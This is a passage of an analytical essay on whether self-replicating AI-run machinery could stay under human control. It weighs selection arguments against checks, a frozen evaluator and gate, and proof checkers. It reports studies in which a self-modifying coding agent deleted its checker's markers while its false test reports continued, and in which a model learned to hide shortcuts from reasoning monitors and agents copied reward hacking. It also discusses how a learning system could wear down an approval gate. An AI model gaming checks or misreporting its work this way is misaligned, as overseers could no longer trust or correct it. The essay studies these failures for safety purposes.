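Sceptics haven't supplied rates either. One reader of the same post accepted that a very large system would converge on self-propagation after a very long time, but expected selection to be so weak, and superintelligent AIs so good at minimising errors, that the effect might not be measurable before the Sun explodes. A commenter under *The Control Problem* thought massively redundant safeguards could make failure unlikely even on geological timescales. Ellen replied that this kind of engineering works where conditions are stable and people know what to protect, but a learning machine keeps changing in ways its original safeguards weren't designed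 to handle. Both readers relied on intuition about the same unmeasured share of variants, so their views are no better supported than Ellen's.

### What cancer suggests

Animal bodies are the best available evidence on long races between spreading and removal. They consist of trillions of cells that copy themselves, and a cell lineage that escapes control can kill the animal.

Cells copy their DNA in three stages, and each catches most of the mistakes left by the one before. The figures are approximate, and the last column is for the 6.4 billion DNA letters in a human cell.

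| Stage | Wrong letters afterwards | Mistakes per cell division |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the matching letter | 1 in 100,000 | 64,000 |
| Proofreading during copying | 1 in 10 million | 640 |
| Mismatch repair after copying | 1 in 10 billion | 0.6 |

Losing part of one stage of DNA error correction has serious effects. People with Lynch syndrome inherit a broken copy of a mismatch-repair gene. For some of these genes, about half of the people with a broken copy develop bowel cancer, compared with roughly 4 per cent of the general population.

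Bodies also remove cells without checking them. The lining of the gut replaces itself every few days, so most mutant cells there are gone before they can do anything, and only mutations in the long-lived stem cells tend to last. A factory could copy this by keeping a few well-guarded original machines and regularly scrapping everything made from them.

A human body goes through around 10¹⁶ cell divisions in a lifetime, and about 40 per cent of Americans are diagnosed with cancer at some point, which works out to one cancer for every 25 million billion divisions. If the plant's variants were as unlikely to escape, a million a day would produce one escape in about 68 million years. Fallible parts can therefore reach extremely low escape rates, though we can't assume that a plant would match cells, whose defences have evolved over a very long time.

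It is also a lifetime average, which hides how the risk changes with age. In 1954 Peter Armitage and Richard Doll noted that deaths from many cancers rise with about the sixth power of age, as if a cell needed seven separate changes to become deadly. On that pattern, the yearly risk at 70 is 64 times the risk at 35. Partial changes build up unnoticed for decades, much as Landry and Ellen expect them to in machinery. In that case, a plant's first 35 years without trouble would be poor evidence about the next 35.

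Starting afresh would greatly reduce this kind of risk. A reader of *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'* suggested that an aligned AI which expected its values to drift might arrange its own destruction on a set date and leave humanity a system for building a new one. If the risk per year rose with the sixth power of age, ten systems running for 50 years each would have a millionth of the total risk of one system running for 500. Restarting would not reduce the total risk if the risk per year were constant. The new system would have to be free of everything the old one had picked up, and people would have to keep the ability to build it, so the machinery would no longer be self-sufficient in Ellen's sense.

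An elephant has dozens of times as many cells as a person and lives about as long. If each of its cells were as likely to turn cancerous as a human cell, hardly any elephant would reach old age. Yet about 5 per cent of captive elephants die of cancer, compared with between 11 and 25 per cent of people. This mismatch is called Peto's paradox, after the epidemiologist Richard Peto, who pointed it out in the 1970s. In recent surveys of hundreds of species, larger animals got somewhat more cancer, but much less than expected from their number of cells. Elephants have about 20 copies of TP53, a gene that makes damaged cells stop dividing or die, while humans have one.

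Petillo asked whether control gets better or worse as a system grows. Animals show that control can keep pace with size, at least from mice to elephants. This is evidence against any general law that control must fall behind in bigger systems, and so against the broadest form of the control inequality.

But as Ellen points out, selection favoured elephants' defences against cancer because elephants that died young of it left fewer calves. A defence that protects people outside the machinery does nothing for the machinery's own survival, so selection wouldn't maintain it and might wear it away. The comparison with elephants therefore supports the claim that machinery could control variants that damage the machinery, but it provides much less evidence about the solvent.

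A second difference is that a tumour normally dies with its host, and the species carries on. Rare exceptions include a contagious tumour that has passed between dogs for thousands of years. If one system runs the whole planet, there is no other host to carry on, so a 40 per cent failure rate per lifetime would be a catastrophe. Running many separate systems would limit how far a fault could spread, but it would also let the systems compete, so that selection could act on them as well.

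### Conditions under which selection never starts

The prospective collaborator who raised Shannon's theorem with Ellen also proposed working out, more generally, when natural selection will and won't start. Their conditions, with replies from Ellen and another participant, were roughly these.

If error-correcting codes make copies exact, selection has no variation to act on. Ellen agreed with the principle but asked how a machine could avoid variation while it learned new code and rebuilt its hardware to suit a changing world. The machine plainly can't avoid variation from learned changes.

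Evolution usually moves in small steps, each of which has to be an advantage. A system could therefore stay safe if every small change to its design were a disadvantage and large jumps were extremely rare. Ellen answered that evolution also puts existing functions to new uses, which needn't happen gradually. The other participant added that a small change in an intelligent system's goals could cause a large change in its behaviour. Both points are plausible, and they make this condition hard to rely on for trained networks, where nobody can map the neighbouring designs.

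Ellen argued that even if a single AI had no rivals, selection could act on the components inside it, much as cancer cells, viruses and stretches of DNA that copy themselves compete inside one body. This is right whenever the number of copies of a component depends on how the component behaves.

A plant could try to break that link by fixing the number of copies of each type of part in advance and retiring every part at the same age, however well it was working. The solvent would then give its scheduler no advantage, since the plant would retire longer-lasting machines at the same age as the rest. A variant could still spread through the whole plant by chance, but if one of 1,000 controllers carries it and all have equal prospects, the probability is one in 1,000. The plant would also lose the ability to copy whatever worked best, which is a large part of the reason for having a system that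 learns.

Other processes, such as deliberate redesign, might change the machinery too quickly for selection to take hold. The other participant thought this would probably be true for a while but doubted that it would be true forever. Ellen asked whether any process could overwhelm *all* selection, even among the parts that reproduce fastest. That standard is stricter than necessary, since only harmful selection has to be overwhelmed. But a redesign process that copies its successes is also a form of selection.

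An AI could act as an immune system, supervising all the other components and stopping any of them from multiplying out of control. Ellen asked whether such a system would last if humans imposed it from outside and it slowed the machinery's growth. The collaborator conceded that selection wouldn't produce it and that people would have to build it on purpose. The collaborator suggested that only the high-level goal of preventing runaway selection would then need to be copied faithfully.

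That would reduce the problem a good deal, because a short goal is much easier to protect than an entire industry. But the supervisor also has to recognise runaway selection. The collaborator admitted that the immune system has to stop every self-replicating variant, since one success is enough for runaway selection, unless it understands the machinery well enough to prevent such variants from arising. They thought this depended on whether an AI could predict or control its own future innovations indefinitely.

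## When checks select for what they miss

Ellen argues that error correction works against its own purpose, because checks remove the variants whose harm they can detect and leave the variants whose harm they can't detect to spread. In Ellen's view, better checks don't solve this, because they also leave behind whatever they miss. Ellen also argues that checks slow the machinery down, so selection will eventually remove the checks.

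These are probably Ellen's best arguments. The first requires only that checks be imperfect, as all real checks are. It doesn't depend on chaos, undecidability or any limit on sensors.

*Toxoplasma*, the rat parasite in Ellen's analogy, also lives in about 30 per cent of people, according to Ellen. The human immune system kills most of the fast-dividing parasites within weeks, but a slow-growing form survives inside cysts in the brain and muscles, usually for life. These survivors rarely do serious harm while the immune system is working, but in people with advanced AIDS they can start multiplying again and cause a fatal inflammation of the brain. The parasite gives up most of its growth by hiding, and a variant in a factory might have to do the same.

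### What a filter leaves behind

Ellen's first argument works only if harmful variants differ in how easily the checks detect them and pass that difference on to their copies. The checks must also improve more slowly than the variants get better at escaping them.

Suppose a plant contains a million harmful components, 100 of which are hard to detect. Each round of checks removes 90 per cent of the ordinary ones but only 10 per cent of the hard-to-detect ones. Assume for now that none of them copies itself.

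| Rounds of checks | Ordinary | Hard to detect | Share that is hard to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,900 | 100 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 99,990 | 90 | 0.09% |
| 2 | 9,999 | 81 | 0.8% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 73 | 7% |
| 4 | 100 | 66 | 40% |
| 5 | 10 | 59 | 86% |

The checks have selected for undetectability, as Ellen predicts, but they have also cut the number of harmful components from a million to 69.

Copying can reverse this success. If every survivor copies itself once per round, the hard-to-detect variants multiply by 1.8 each round and number more than 12 million after 20 rounds, while the ordinary ones still die out. If each survivor copies itself only once every 20 rounds on average, both kinds die out.

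Malaria tests have selected for parasites that they miss. Many rapid tests detect a protein called HRP2 in the patient's blood. Some parasites lack the gene for it, so people carrying them can test negative, go untreated and infect others. In 2016, researchers found such parasites in about four in five of the malaria patients they sampled at one hospital in Eritrea. The country then switched to tests for a different protein, which the parasite needs to get energy and so can't easily lose.

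### Organisms that evolved to pass a test

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how Charles Ofria produced the same effect by accident. His digital organisms were programs that copied themselves and mutated. Those that performed certain tasks ran faster, and so copied themselves faster. To study how organisms cope with a high mutation rate, Ofria had to stop them from simply getting faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

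Copying rates stayed level at first but later began to rise. The test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs, and they had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. Ofria then changed the test to use the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. Rates still rose, though less than before, because some organisms now performed the tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test.

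A mutant took the test only once, so a single lucky pass cleared it and all its exact copies. If Ofria had required ten passes in a row, an organism that performed the tasks half the time would have had about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing. One that performed them a twentieth of the time would still have had a 60 per cent chance, but would have gained much less speed.

The check that finally worked tracked copying rates along each line of descent and deleted any organism that would otherwise have out-copied its ancestors. It measured what selection rewarded, so an organism couldn't escape it and still benefit from being fast.

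This is selection in the strict sense, because the organisms had no goals or notion of a test, and nobody trained them. But Ofria could see everything they did and knew exactly what to measure. A plant could use the same idea by investigating any component that is becoming more common, whatever its test results. That would flag the scheduler that favours the harmful solvent, but it would also flag every good new design, and someone would still have to find out how the scheduler was affecting the groundwater.

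Lehman and colleagues chose 32 stories from 90 submissions as a kind of greatest hits, so the collection can't show how often checks fail like this. But they think selecting for something other than what the researcher intended is probably the most common surprise in their field.

### A coding agent that removed the markers

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The agent is a program that uses a language model to write software. The system tests each new version on coding tasks and archives every version that can still edit code. Versions with higher scores are more likely to become the parents of later ones. The agent's tools and procedures change, but the language model stays the same. Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks the agent solved on one benchmark rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

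The team also tried to use this process to correct a fault: the language model sometimes wrote that it had run a tool, such as a software test, when it had not. The researchers added special markers to the agent's records so that a checker could detect these false reports, and scored each version from 0 to 2. In 150 rounds, one version scored 1.67 without tampering with the check. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes in its lineage, by removing the markers against its instructions. The false reports continued, but the checker could no longer detect them.

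The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agent while it rewrote itself. They found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the agent could see the code, so hiding it reduced the cheating but didn't eliminate it.

The process was closer to breeding than to Ofria's experiment, because the researchers chose the score that determined which versions were likely to have descendants. Each parent also used the records of its own tests to propose a change, so two steps were enough to defeat a check that random mutation might have taken very long to get past. This is evidence against expecting escape to be slow because evolution is slow. But one cheating version with a perfect score is only the start of the process Ellen describes, and the archive recorded every change, so people could trace the score to the edit that produced it.

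### Training and imitation

Training can make a check unreliable even when there is only a single model and no population of variants. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from the production models, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

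Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent over the run, while mentions of them in its reasoning fell by 61 per cent. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

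If the 26 per cent rise applies to the shortcuts themselves, every 1,000 shortcuts at the start, 112 of them silent, had become 1,260 by the end, about 459 of them silent. Someone monitoring the run by counting mentions would have thought the problem had more than halved.

This run suggests how a check can fail once its results feed into training. It isn't evidence of selection among components, because nothing in it reproduced. A plant that retrained its models every day might have its checks fail this way long before selection among copies had time to matter.

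Cheating can also spread among agents that nobody retrains or replaces. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents built on released models with fixed weights. The agents worked on programming problems that included a faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking their instructions. In the first experiment, 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated. When a shared record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 per cent of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

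Detecting cheats didn't stop cheating from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. An honest warning in the team's chat worked better. A single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

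Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds. Where they posted warnings, the share was 12 per cent at the end. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of other agents.

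No agent left more copies of itself than another, so the cheating spread by imitation, and only weakly. Of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first problem had come with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. The habit seems to have depended mostly on what the agents could still read, so deleting rejected work would probably do more good than labelling it. Susceptibility also varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time.

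### Whether selection would remove the checks

Ellen's second argument reverses the parasite comparison. If people restrain the machinery for their own benefit, they are its parasites in evolutionary terms, and a host does better without parasites. Evolution maintains the human immune system and elephants' defences against cancer because they protect the animals that have them. Ellen expects selection to work against any barrier that protects someone else.

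Selection can weaken checks only when several systems, or several parts of one system, compete and differ in how strictly they check themselves. Suppose a check makes factories build 2 per cent fewer new factories in each round, and one factory in 1,000 lacks it. If nothing else intervenes, factories without the check make up half the total after about 342 rounds. If the check reduces building by 10 per cent, this takes about 66 rounds. If there is only one factory, or every factory must use the same check before it can build anything, there are no unchecked rivals to outgrow the checked factories.

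Checks that use up resources can survive competition if they bring enough benefit in return. Boudry and Friederich cite aviation, which became much safer while airlines competed fiercely, because passengers cared about safety and regulators insisted on it. Self-sufficient machinery would have no passengers to demand safety, so the example supports the critics less than it first seems to.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* how pressure for efficiency can remove a safety check. They started with programs that confirmed they had permission before every protected action. Language models then repeatedly edited the programs to make them cheaper to run, and the researchers tested each version against the full set of rules. One way to save money was to reuse an earlier permission instead of checking again. This was safe until the researchers introduced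 a new way of withdrawing permission, which none of the earlier tests had covered. Of 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited, 22 then behaved unsafely. The original programs, which checked every time, all remained correct.

In a further experiment, the researchers used the Darwin Gödel Machine's own code for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. In 22 of 48 runs, the system kept the same unsafe program through 100 rounds of editing. The archive in each of those runs contained a correct program, but the system was still ranking programs by scores from before the change. When the researchers updated the scores after 20 rounds and let editing continue to round 60, all 48 runs ended with programs that passed the original tests, though three of them were still unsafe in independent tests.

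The researchers in these experiments selected programs for low cost, and the tests no longer matched the environment. No program concealed its behavior from the tests. A system can also detect a failure and not correct it. When the current program and all its proposed replacements failed the tests, keeping the current program left an unsafe one running every time, while returning to the original restored safety every time.

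Ellen's argument holds only if safety sacrifices a lot of efficiency, but in this study most of the possible efficiency gains didn't require giving up the check. In the main comparison, programs that had to pass every test in each round ended up fully correct and still cut the resources they needed to run by more than 43 per cent on average, not counting the resources used for testing.

### Blind selection and breeding

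Hendrycks argues that natural selection will make AI systems selfish. His argument relies on the same three conditions for selection as Landry and Ellen's: variation, retention, and unequal survival or copying. Boudry and Friederich point out that dog breeding meets all three, yet breeders have produced many docile dogs by killing aggressive ones or stopping them from reproducing. They think Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it will act on AI, then a narrower one, *blind* selection, to conclude that it will make AI selfish.

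They describe selection as a matter of degree, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. A process is more Darwinian if, for example, small changes have small effects and success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck. They expect AI to be a weak case of selection, mainly because its designers decide which systems get copied. The designers also make large, planned changes and borrow ideas freely from one another's systems.

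Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be very dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves without human control and competing for resources. The machinery in Landry and Ellen's argument is feral in this sense by definition. But Boudry and Friederich don't think selection would then have to be blind. An advanced AI could plan its own successors, perhaps with more foresight than any human breeder, and they ask why it would rely on clumsy trial and error instead.

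People who deliberately select for one trait can still overlook another. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that breeders "can act only on external and visible characters." They add the example of potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous, though nobody had bred them to be.

Weeds are even closer to Ellen's case. For centuries, rice farmers in China pulled up barnyard grass by hand, and the plants they missed were mostly those that looked like rice. Some barnyard grass is now hard to tell from young rice. The farmers had foresight and decided which plants lived, yet they selected for weeds they didn't want. An industrial plant's planners could likewise skillfully breed schedulers for long machine life while unknowingly selecting for any harm their sensors don't measure.

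Hendrycks also considered whether an AI might hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI with a motive to hide selfishness must already be selfish, so the argument may be circular. They add that in a truly Darwinian version, the deception would have to build up over many generations without the designers responding effectively, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that.

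Ofria's organisms weaken the first reply, because they came to behave differently under test without having any motive. They also show that such behaviour can build up over generations before anyone notices. But Ofria did notice and eventually stopped it, so Ellen has to explain why no person or supervising AI would do the same in a plant that runs for centuries.

### Keeping checks out of the loop

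A check selects only if its results affect what the plant keeps or copies. Designers can therefore keep the results of some checks out of that decision. Google does something similar in training by not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the accidental penalty as an example of why. Developers can easily lose this protection if they retrain a model every time its reasoning looks bad and stop only when it looks good, because they are then selecting for reasoning that looks good again.

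Hiding a check from the system is a weaker measure. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) describes a system called AIDE², which keeps a change to its own code only after a hidden evaluation. The agent can't study the evaluation, but the result still decides which changes survive, so selection can favour whatever the evaluation misses. The same was true of the hidden checker in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

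An occasional audit comes closer to staying outside the selection loop. Suppose a plant examines one component in 10,000 each round, much more thoroughly than usual. Escaping the audit would improve a variant's chance of surviving a round by at most 0.01 per cent, so selection for escaping it would be very weak. But if the variant had a million carriers, the audit would examine about 100 of them. Once the audit found the harm, the plant could improve its everyday checks and remove the whole lineage. Such removals would still favour lineages the audit couldn't recognise, but they would be rare, so this selection would act in few rounds.

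Varying the checks also helps, though how the plant combines them matters. Suppose it has ten different checks, each of which catches every harmful variant that lacks a way past it. If the plant picks one at random each round, a variant that can get past one of them survives a tenth of the time, so it must leave more than ten copies per round to spread. Each further check it can get past improves its chances, so selection can build up evasion one step at a time. If the plant runs all ten every round, a variant that can get past nine does no better than one that can get past none, so selection can't build up evasion gradually. Running all ten takes ten times as many checks per round, and it fails if they all miss the same place, such as groundwater where none of them has a sensor.

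Another option is to judge a component by its descendants, as Ofria eventually did. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that uses the results of all of an agent's descendants to guide its search. Its designers wanted better coding agents, not safer ones, but a plant could use the same kind of records to trace recurring harm to a common ancestor that had passed its own tests.

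The checks can also evolve. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which a reviewing agent evolves together with the coding agent whose work it judges. This addresses Ellen's assumption that checks improve too slowly. But a reviewer can improve only if something reveals its mistakes. The Red Queen system runs a full benchmark after the review. A plant that had never measured its groundwater would have nothing to correct a reviewer that kept approving the solvent.

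Other developers are giving the system control over more of the process. The Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't alter its own rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that a later system, Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. If a system could edit its checks in the same way, a change that weakened them could survive by passing the weakened checks.

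## Whether a fixed core can govern a system that keeps learning

Designers could stop a system from weakening its own checks by giving it a fixed core, an unchanging part that judges or limits changes to the rest. Ellen thinks this leads to a dilemma. If the machinery stays similar enough to its original design to be checked against old copies, it can't learn enough to survive in a changing world, but if it does learn enough, no old copy shows what its new code should look like.

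Any single part faces this dilemma, but a system can freeze some parts and let others learn. In 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting from random moves. Within hours it was stronger than the best existing chess program. Training changed its whole network, but not the code that contained the rules and determined who had won. Living things also combine fixed and changing parts. Cows and peas last shared an ancestor more than a billion years ago, yet their versions of histone H4, a protein that DNA winds around, differ in only two of 102 amino acids.

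Both examples are easier than the chip plant's problem. A short program can determine who has won at chess, but not whether a new solvent is safe. Histone H4 has hardly changed because organisms with a damaged version mostly died, but machinery could lose a part that protects people and still run just as well.

### Shulman's probes and Landry's auditorium

In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman imagined a civilisation that sends out self-copying probes to settle other galaxies and wants them to create happy lives once they have nowhere left to settle. Each probe might carry many exabytes of software and data. Shulman estimated that the instruction to make this switch might add only a billionth to the total. Error-correcting codes could protect that instruction from mutation far better than living things protect their DNA.

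Ellen told Shulman, in an exchange posted by Ellen as Remmelt, that error-correcting codes couldn't work for software that keeps learning. Shulman replied that Ellen was overstating the codes' role. He said that the codes keep the same programs available for eons, and that those programs can evaluate later changes. He agreed that codes don't cover every change that comes from learning, but thought such changes might preserve a system's good or terrible properties for other reasons.

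This answers half of the dilemma well. The plant doesn't need an old copy of the scheduler as a reference for the new one, as long as it has an old copy of whatever judges schedulers.

Ellen passed the reply to Landry, who objected to any plan of the form "optimise X until condition Z, then follow directive Q". Nothing ensures that Q will survive a long period of optimising X, or that the system will recognise Z when it occurs. Landry also thought a short Q would leave too much unspecified, while a full one would be so burdensome that the optimising process would gradually remove it. Landry compared Q to one person trying to command 100,000 people yelling at one another in an auditorium.

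Error-correcting codes are best at storing data exactly over long periods, so the worry about Q's survival is weak if the system can't edit Q. The auditorium comparison assumes that a directive's influence depends on its size, which is true of a voice in a crowd but not of a part that must approve every change. For example, a release server's secret key can be as short as 32 bytes, but no controller will install a 40-gigabyte update without a signature made with it.

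Landry's point about specification is stronger. "Don't poison anyone" is short only because people already know what poison is. A system that already knows a lot of chemistry and medicine can also use a short directive that relies on that knowledge. But if retraining changes what the system counts as poison, the directive may no longer protect people, even though every bit of it is unchanged. Designers would therefore have to freeze the part of the system that interprets the directive, along with the directive itself.

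### An evaluator, a gate and a periphery

Shulman, Lukas Finnveden and Jess Riedel describe such a design in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They argue that AI that can do everything people can would let an institution pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They agree with Ellen that error correction "does not protect against unpredictable changes that arise from correct processing of data". They would therefore give the most power to systems that have changed little since people tested them, and have those systems supervise the ones that learn.

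In the plant, this could mean three parts. The evaluator is a frozen AI model that judges proposed changes. The gate is a small program that alone can install them. The periphery is everything else, including the schedulers, and keeps learning. A change would go through five steps:

1. Part of the periphery proposes a change, such as a retrained scheduler.
2. The gate loads several fresh copies of the evaluator from protected storage.
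3. Each copy reads a different summary of the change and gives a verdict.
4. If enough copies approve, the gate installs the change on a few machines.
5. If those machines work safely, the gate installs it everywhere. It then erases the copies of the evaluator, along with anything they have learned.

A commenter under *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* suggested much the same design, with redundancy keeping the controller immutable while the systems it controls adapt, and asked whether anyone had a strong refutation. The design could fail in more than one place.

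The gate checks only changes that someone proposes, so it misses tool wear, variation between batches of parts, and new connections between machines. In a footnote to *Designing for perpetual control*, Ellen asks whether keeping the most important parts stable is enough, or whether hidden, distributed or cascading changes elsewhere could still make the machine unsafe. A gate that covers only software is clearly not enough. The plant could also treat every new batch of parts as a proposal and test a sample, but it would need regular inspections to find changes that happen after installation.

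The periphery might also revise and resubmit a harmful change after each rejection. If the change has a one-in-a-thousand chance of approval on each attempt, 1,000 independent attempts give it a 63 per cent chance. A proposer that learns from rejections could succeed much sooner, because the evaluator never changes. The gate would have to limit the number of attempts and treat repeated rejections as a reason to investigate the proposer.

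Summaries are another weak point. If a scheduler proposes a solvent that the periphery invented 80 years after the evaluator was frozen, the evaluator has to learn new chemistry before it can judge, and the periphery could present that chemistry misleadingly. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests giving copies the evidence in different orders and letting them discuss what further copies should read. Less-informed copies could also check whether better-informed ones have abandoned a rule they were never supposed to break. These precautions would probably catch a lot of manipulation. But every summary draws on the same sensors, and if none of them measures groundwater, all the copies could approve the solvent.

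The small trial in step 4 catches only harm that appears quickly and under ordinary conditions. A system could behave well until it receives the factors of a huge number that nobody has been able to factor. It could check them by multiplying them together, but testers couldn't produce them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest supervising a system whenever it meets such an unprecedented input, and examining its internal workings.

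When the copies of the evaluator can't agree, a cautious institution can refuse the change. In the extreme, it could halt all technological progress. So Ellen's dilemma remains, but the design lets people decide in each case how much adaptability to give up.

The three think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. They assume that its first AI systems already have roughly the right goals and the institution is dominant enough to use slow and expensive methods. They focus mainly on keeping values stable, which wouldn't help a plant that didn't know about the well.

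### Changes that come with proofs

A gate could rely less on judgement by demanding a proof that each change is an improvement. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an extreme version of this in 2003, the Gödel machine. It runs an ordinary program for acting in the world, alongside another that searches systematically for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, its environment and its utility, which is the score it tries to maximise. It can rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that

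expected utility if it switches now > expected utility if it keeps searching.

A Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite has higher expected utility than continuing to search, which includes the chance of finding an even better rewrite later. Schmidhuber could therefore show that every rewrite the machine makes is the best choice available, given its axioms. However, useful changes rarely come with such a proof, and nobody has built a practical Gödel machine. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests instead of proofs, and it learned to remove the markers its checker used.

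Replacing the proof searcher leads to a problem that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named the Löbian obstacle in 2013. Suppose an agent A acts only if it can prove, in a formal theory T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor B that follows the same rule with the same theory. A can't foresee everything B will do, but it knows that B will do only what T proves safe. To conclude that B's actions will be safe, A has to prove the following for every action b:

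if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.

A consistent theory T can't prove, for every statement P, that if T proves P, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T also proves P. If T could prove this for every P, it would therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

A could give B a weaker theory that T can prove sound, but B's successor would then need an even weaker one. A line of agents that began with 100 theories, each able to prove the next one sound, would have none left after 99 handovers. Researchers have since found partial solutions, some of which replace certainty with probabilities.

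A fixed core mostly avoids the obstacle. If B has to submit every proof to the same checker that A used, A doesn't need to trust B's reasoning in general. The problem returns if the plant has to replace the checker, for instance because it can no longer make the chip the checker runs on. The system can still prove that the new checker accepts exactly the same proofs as the old one, because that claim is only about how the two programs behave. It can't prove that the conclusions of those proofs are all true, but people who trusted the old checker have no new reason to doubt the new one.

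Neither checker tests whether a theorem is true of the actual groundwater. A valid proof can reach a false conclusion if an axiom is false, and people make mistakes in axioms even when they describe only computers. The cryptography consultancy Symbolic Software (2026) reported faults in software from Cryspen, a company that formally verifies cryptographic code. Some of Cryspen's proofs about the signature standard ML-DSA were unsound because they relied on a wrong description of what certain processor instructions do.

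Other faults can lie just outside the verified part. Five days earlier, Symbolic Software had described a message counter in a Cryspen library that returned to zero after reaching its maximum, so the program reused numbers that must never repeat. This could let an attacker forge messages. Another fault was in an unverified wrapper around verified code.

AI can write the proofs, as Claude did for 123 libraries. But if the periphery wrote its own specifications, it could prove a property that was true but useless, such as that the scheduler never opens a valve the plant doesn't have. The specifications therefore need to be in the fixed core too.

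### What checks the checker

Ellen argues that adding a controller only repeats the problem. According to *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’*, a controller has to keep learning to keep up with the machinery, and it has to maintain itself because its hardware wears out. It therefore becomes self-sufficient learning machinery, or merges with the machinery it controls, and needs a controller of its own. That controller needs another, and so on without end.

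The regress of checkers can end with a program that people fully understand if a checker can be much simpler than what it checks. This is possible in mathematics, where a huge AI model can spend weeks searching for a proof and a small program called a kernel can then check every step. The kernel of HOL Light, a well-known proof assistant, has only about 400 lines, so people can read all of it. Researchers have also verified a version of HOL Light down to machine code.

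Larger kernels are less reassuring. Researchers working on a verified version of Coq, another widely used proof assistant, wrote in 2020 that people had found about one critical bug in it a year. The plant could require two unrelated kernels to accept each proof, so that a false proof would have to exploit a bug in both. The chips running the kernels would still wear out, but the kernels don't need to learn, so the plant could keep making the same chip. It could check new chips against old ones on the same proofs before retiring the old ones.

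However, a kernel can't determine what is worth proving, so the evaluator has to. The evaluator might be a network with billions of weights and undiscovered mistakes. Freezing it prevents new mistakes but preserves the old ones, and the periphery has centuries to find them. If the plant instead replaces the evaluator every 20 years, something has to judge each replacement, and the same choice between freezing and replacing applies to whatever does the judging.

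A small checker therefore ends the regress for properties that people can state formally, but not for harms that only a judge would recognise. People could end the regress for those harms by approving each new evaluator themselves. The machinery would then no longer be self-sufficient, which seems an advantage of the design unless the machinery could carry on without their approval.

### One system or a population of parts

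Another commenter under the same post asked how a single superintelligence with no rivals could evolve. Ellen again answered that selection acts on the parts inside it. Ellen also notes that hardware parts depend on one another much more rigidly than organisms do, so that one broken transistor can stop a whole circuit.

The gate would limit this selection. If every factory builds only what the gate approves, a part can spread only by meeting the gate's criteria or by bypassing the gate.

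The rigid dependence that Ellen describes makes the gate harder for hardware to bypass. A bacterium carries everything it needs to divide, but a rogue robot would need a mine, a refinery and a chip plant to copy itself, and each could be set up to reject orders that the gate hadn't signed. Software is harder to contain because a program can copy itself into any writable memory it can reach.

The plant might have 1,000 copies of the gate, which also form a population. If they are identical, selection has nothing to act on. If a faulty chip makes one approve too much, the machinery around it may grow faster and build more gates like it. But engineers handle this kind of variation best, because every gate should do exactly the same thing and the others can detect the difference.

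### What fidelity costs

A fixed core that works perfectly might still be outcompeted by systems without one. Ellen argues that designs that mutate freely become better than rigid ones at using resources and multiplying, so a single group that launched a flexible design could overrun everyone else. But Ellen also asks whether a design without the safeguards would have an advantage.

Paul Christiano thought that preserving human values would lose very little efficiency, even over cosmological time, and cited Shulman's example of probes that settle space. These probes would carry an extra directive to create welfare, but only after they ran out of places to settle. Until then, they could behave just like rivals whose only goal was to spread. Shulman estimated that carrying the directive might slow a probe by a trillionth, which would leave it a hundredth of a light year behind after its rivals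 had travelled 10 billion light years. Because the universe is expanding, probes can reach only so many galaxies, so a small disadvantage has limited time to grow.

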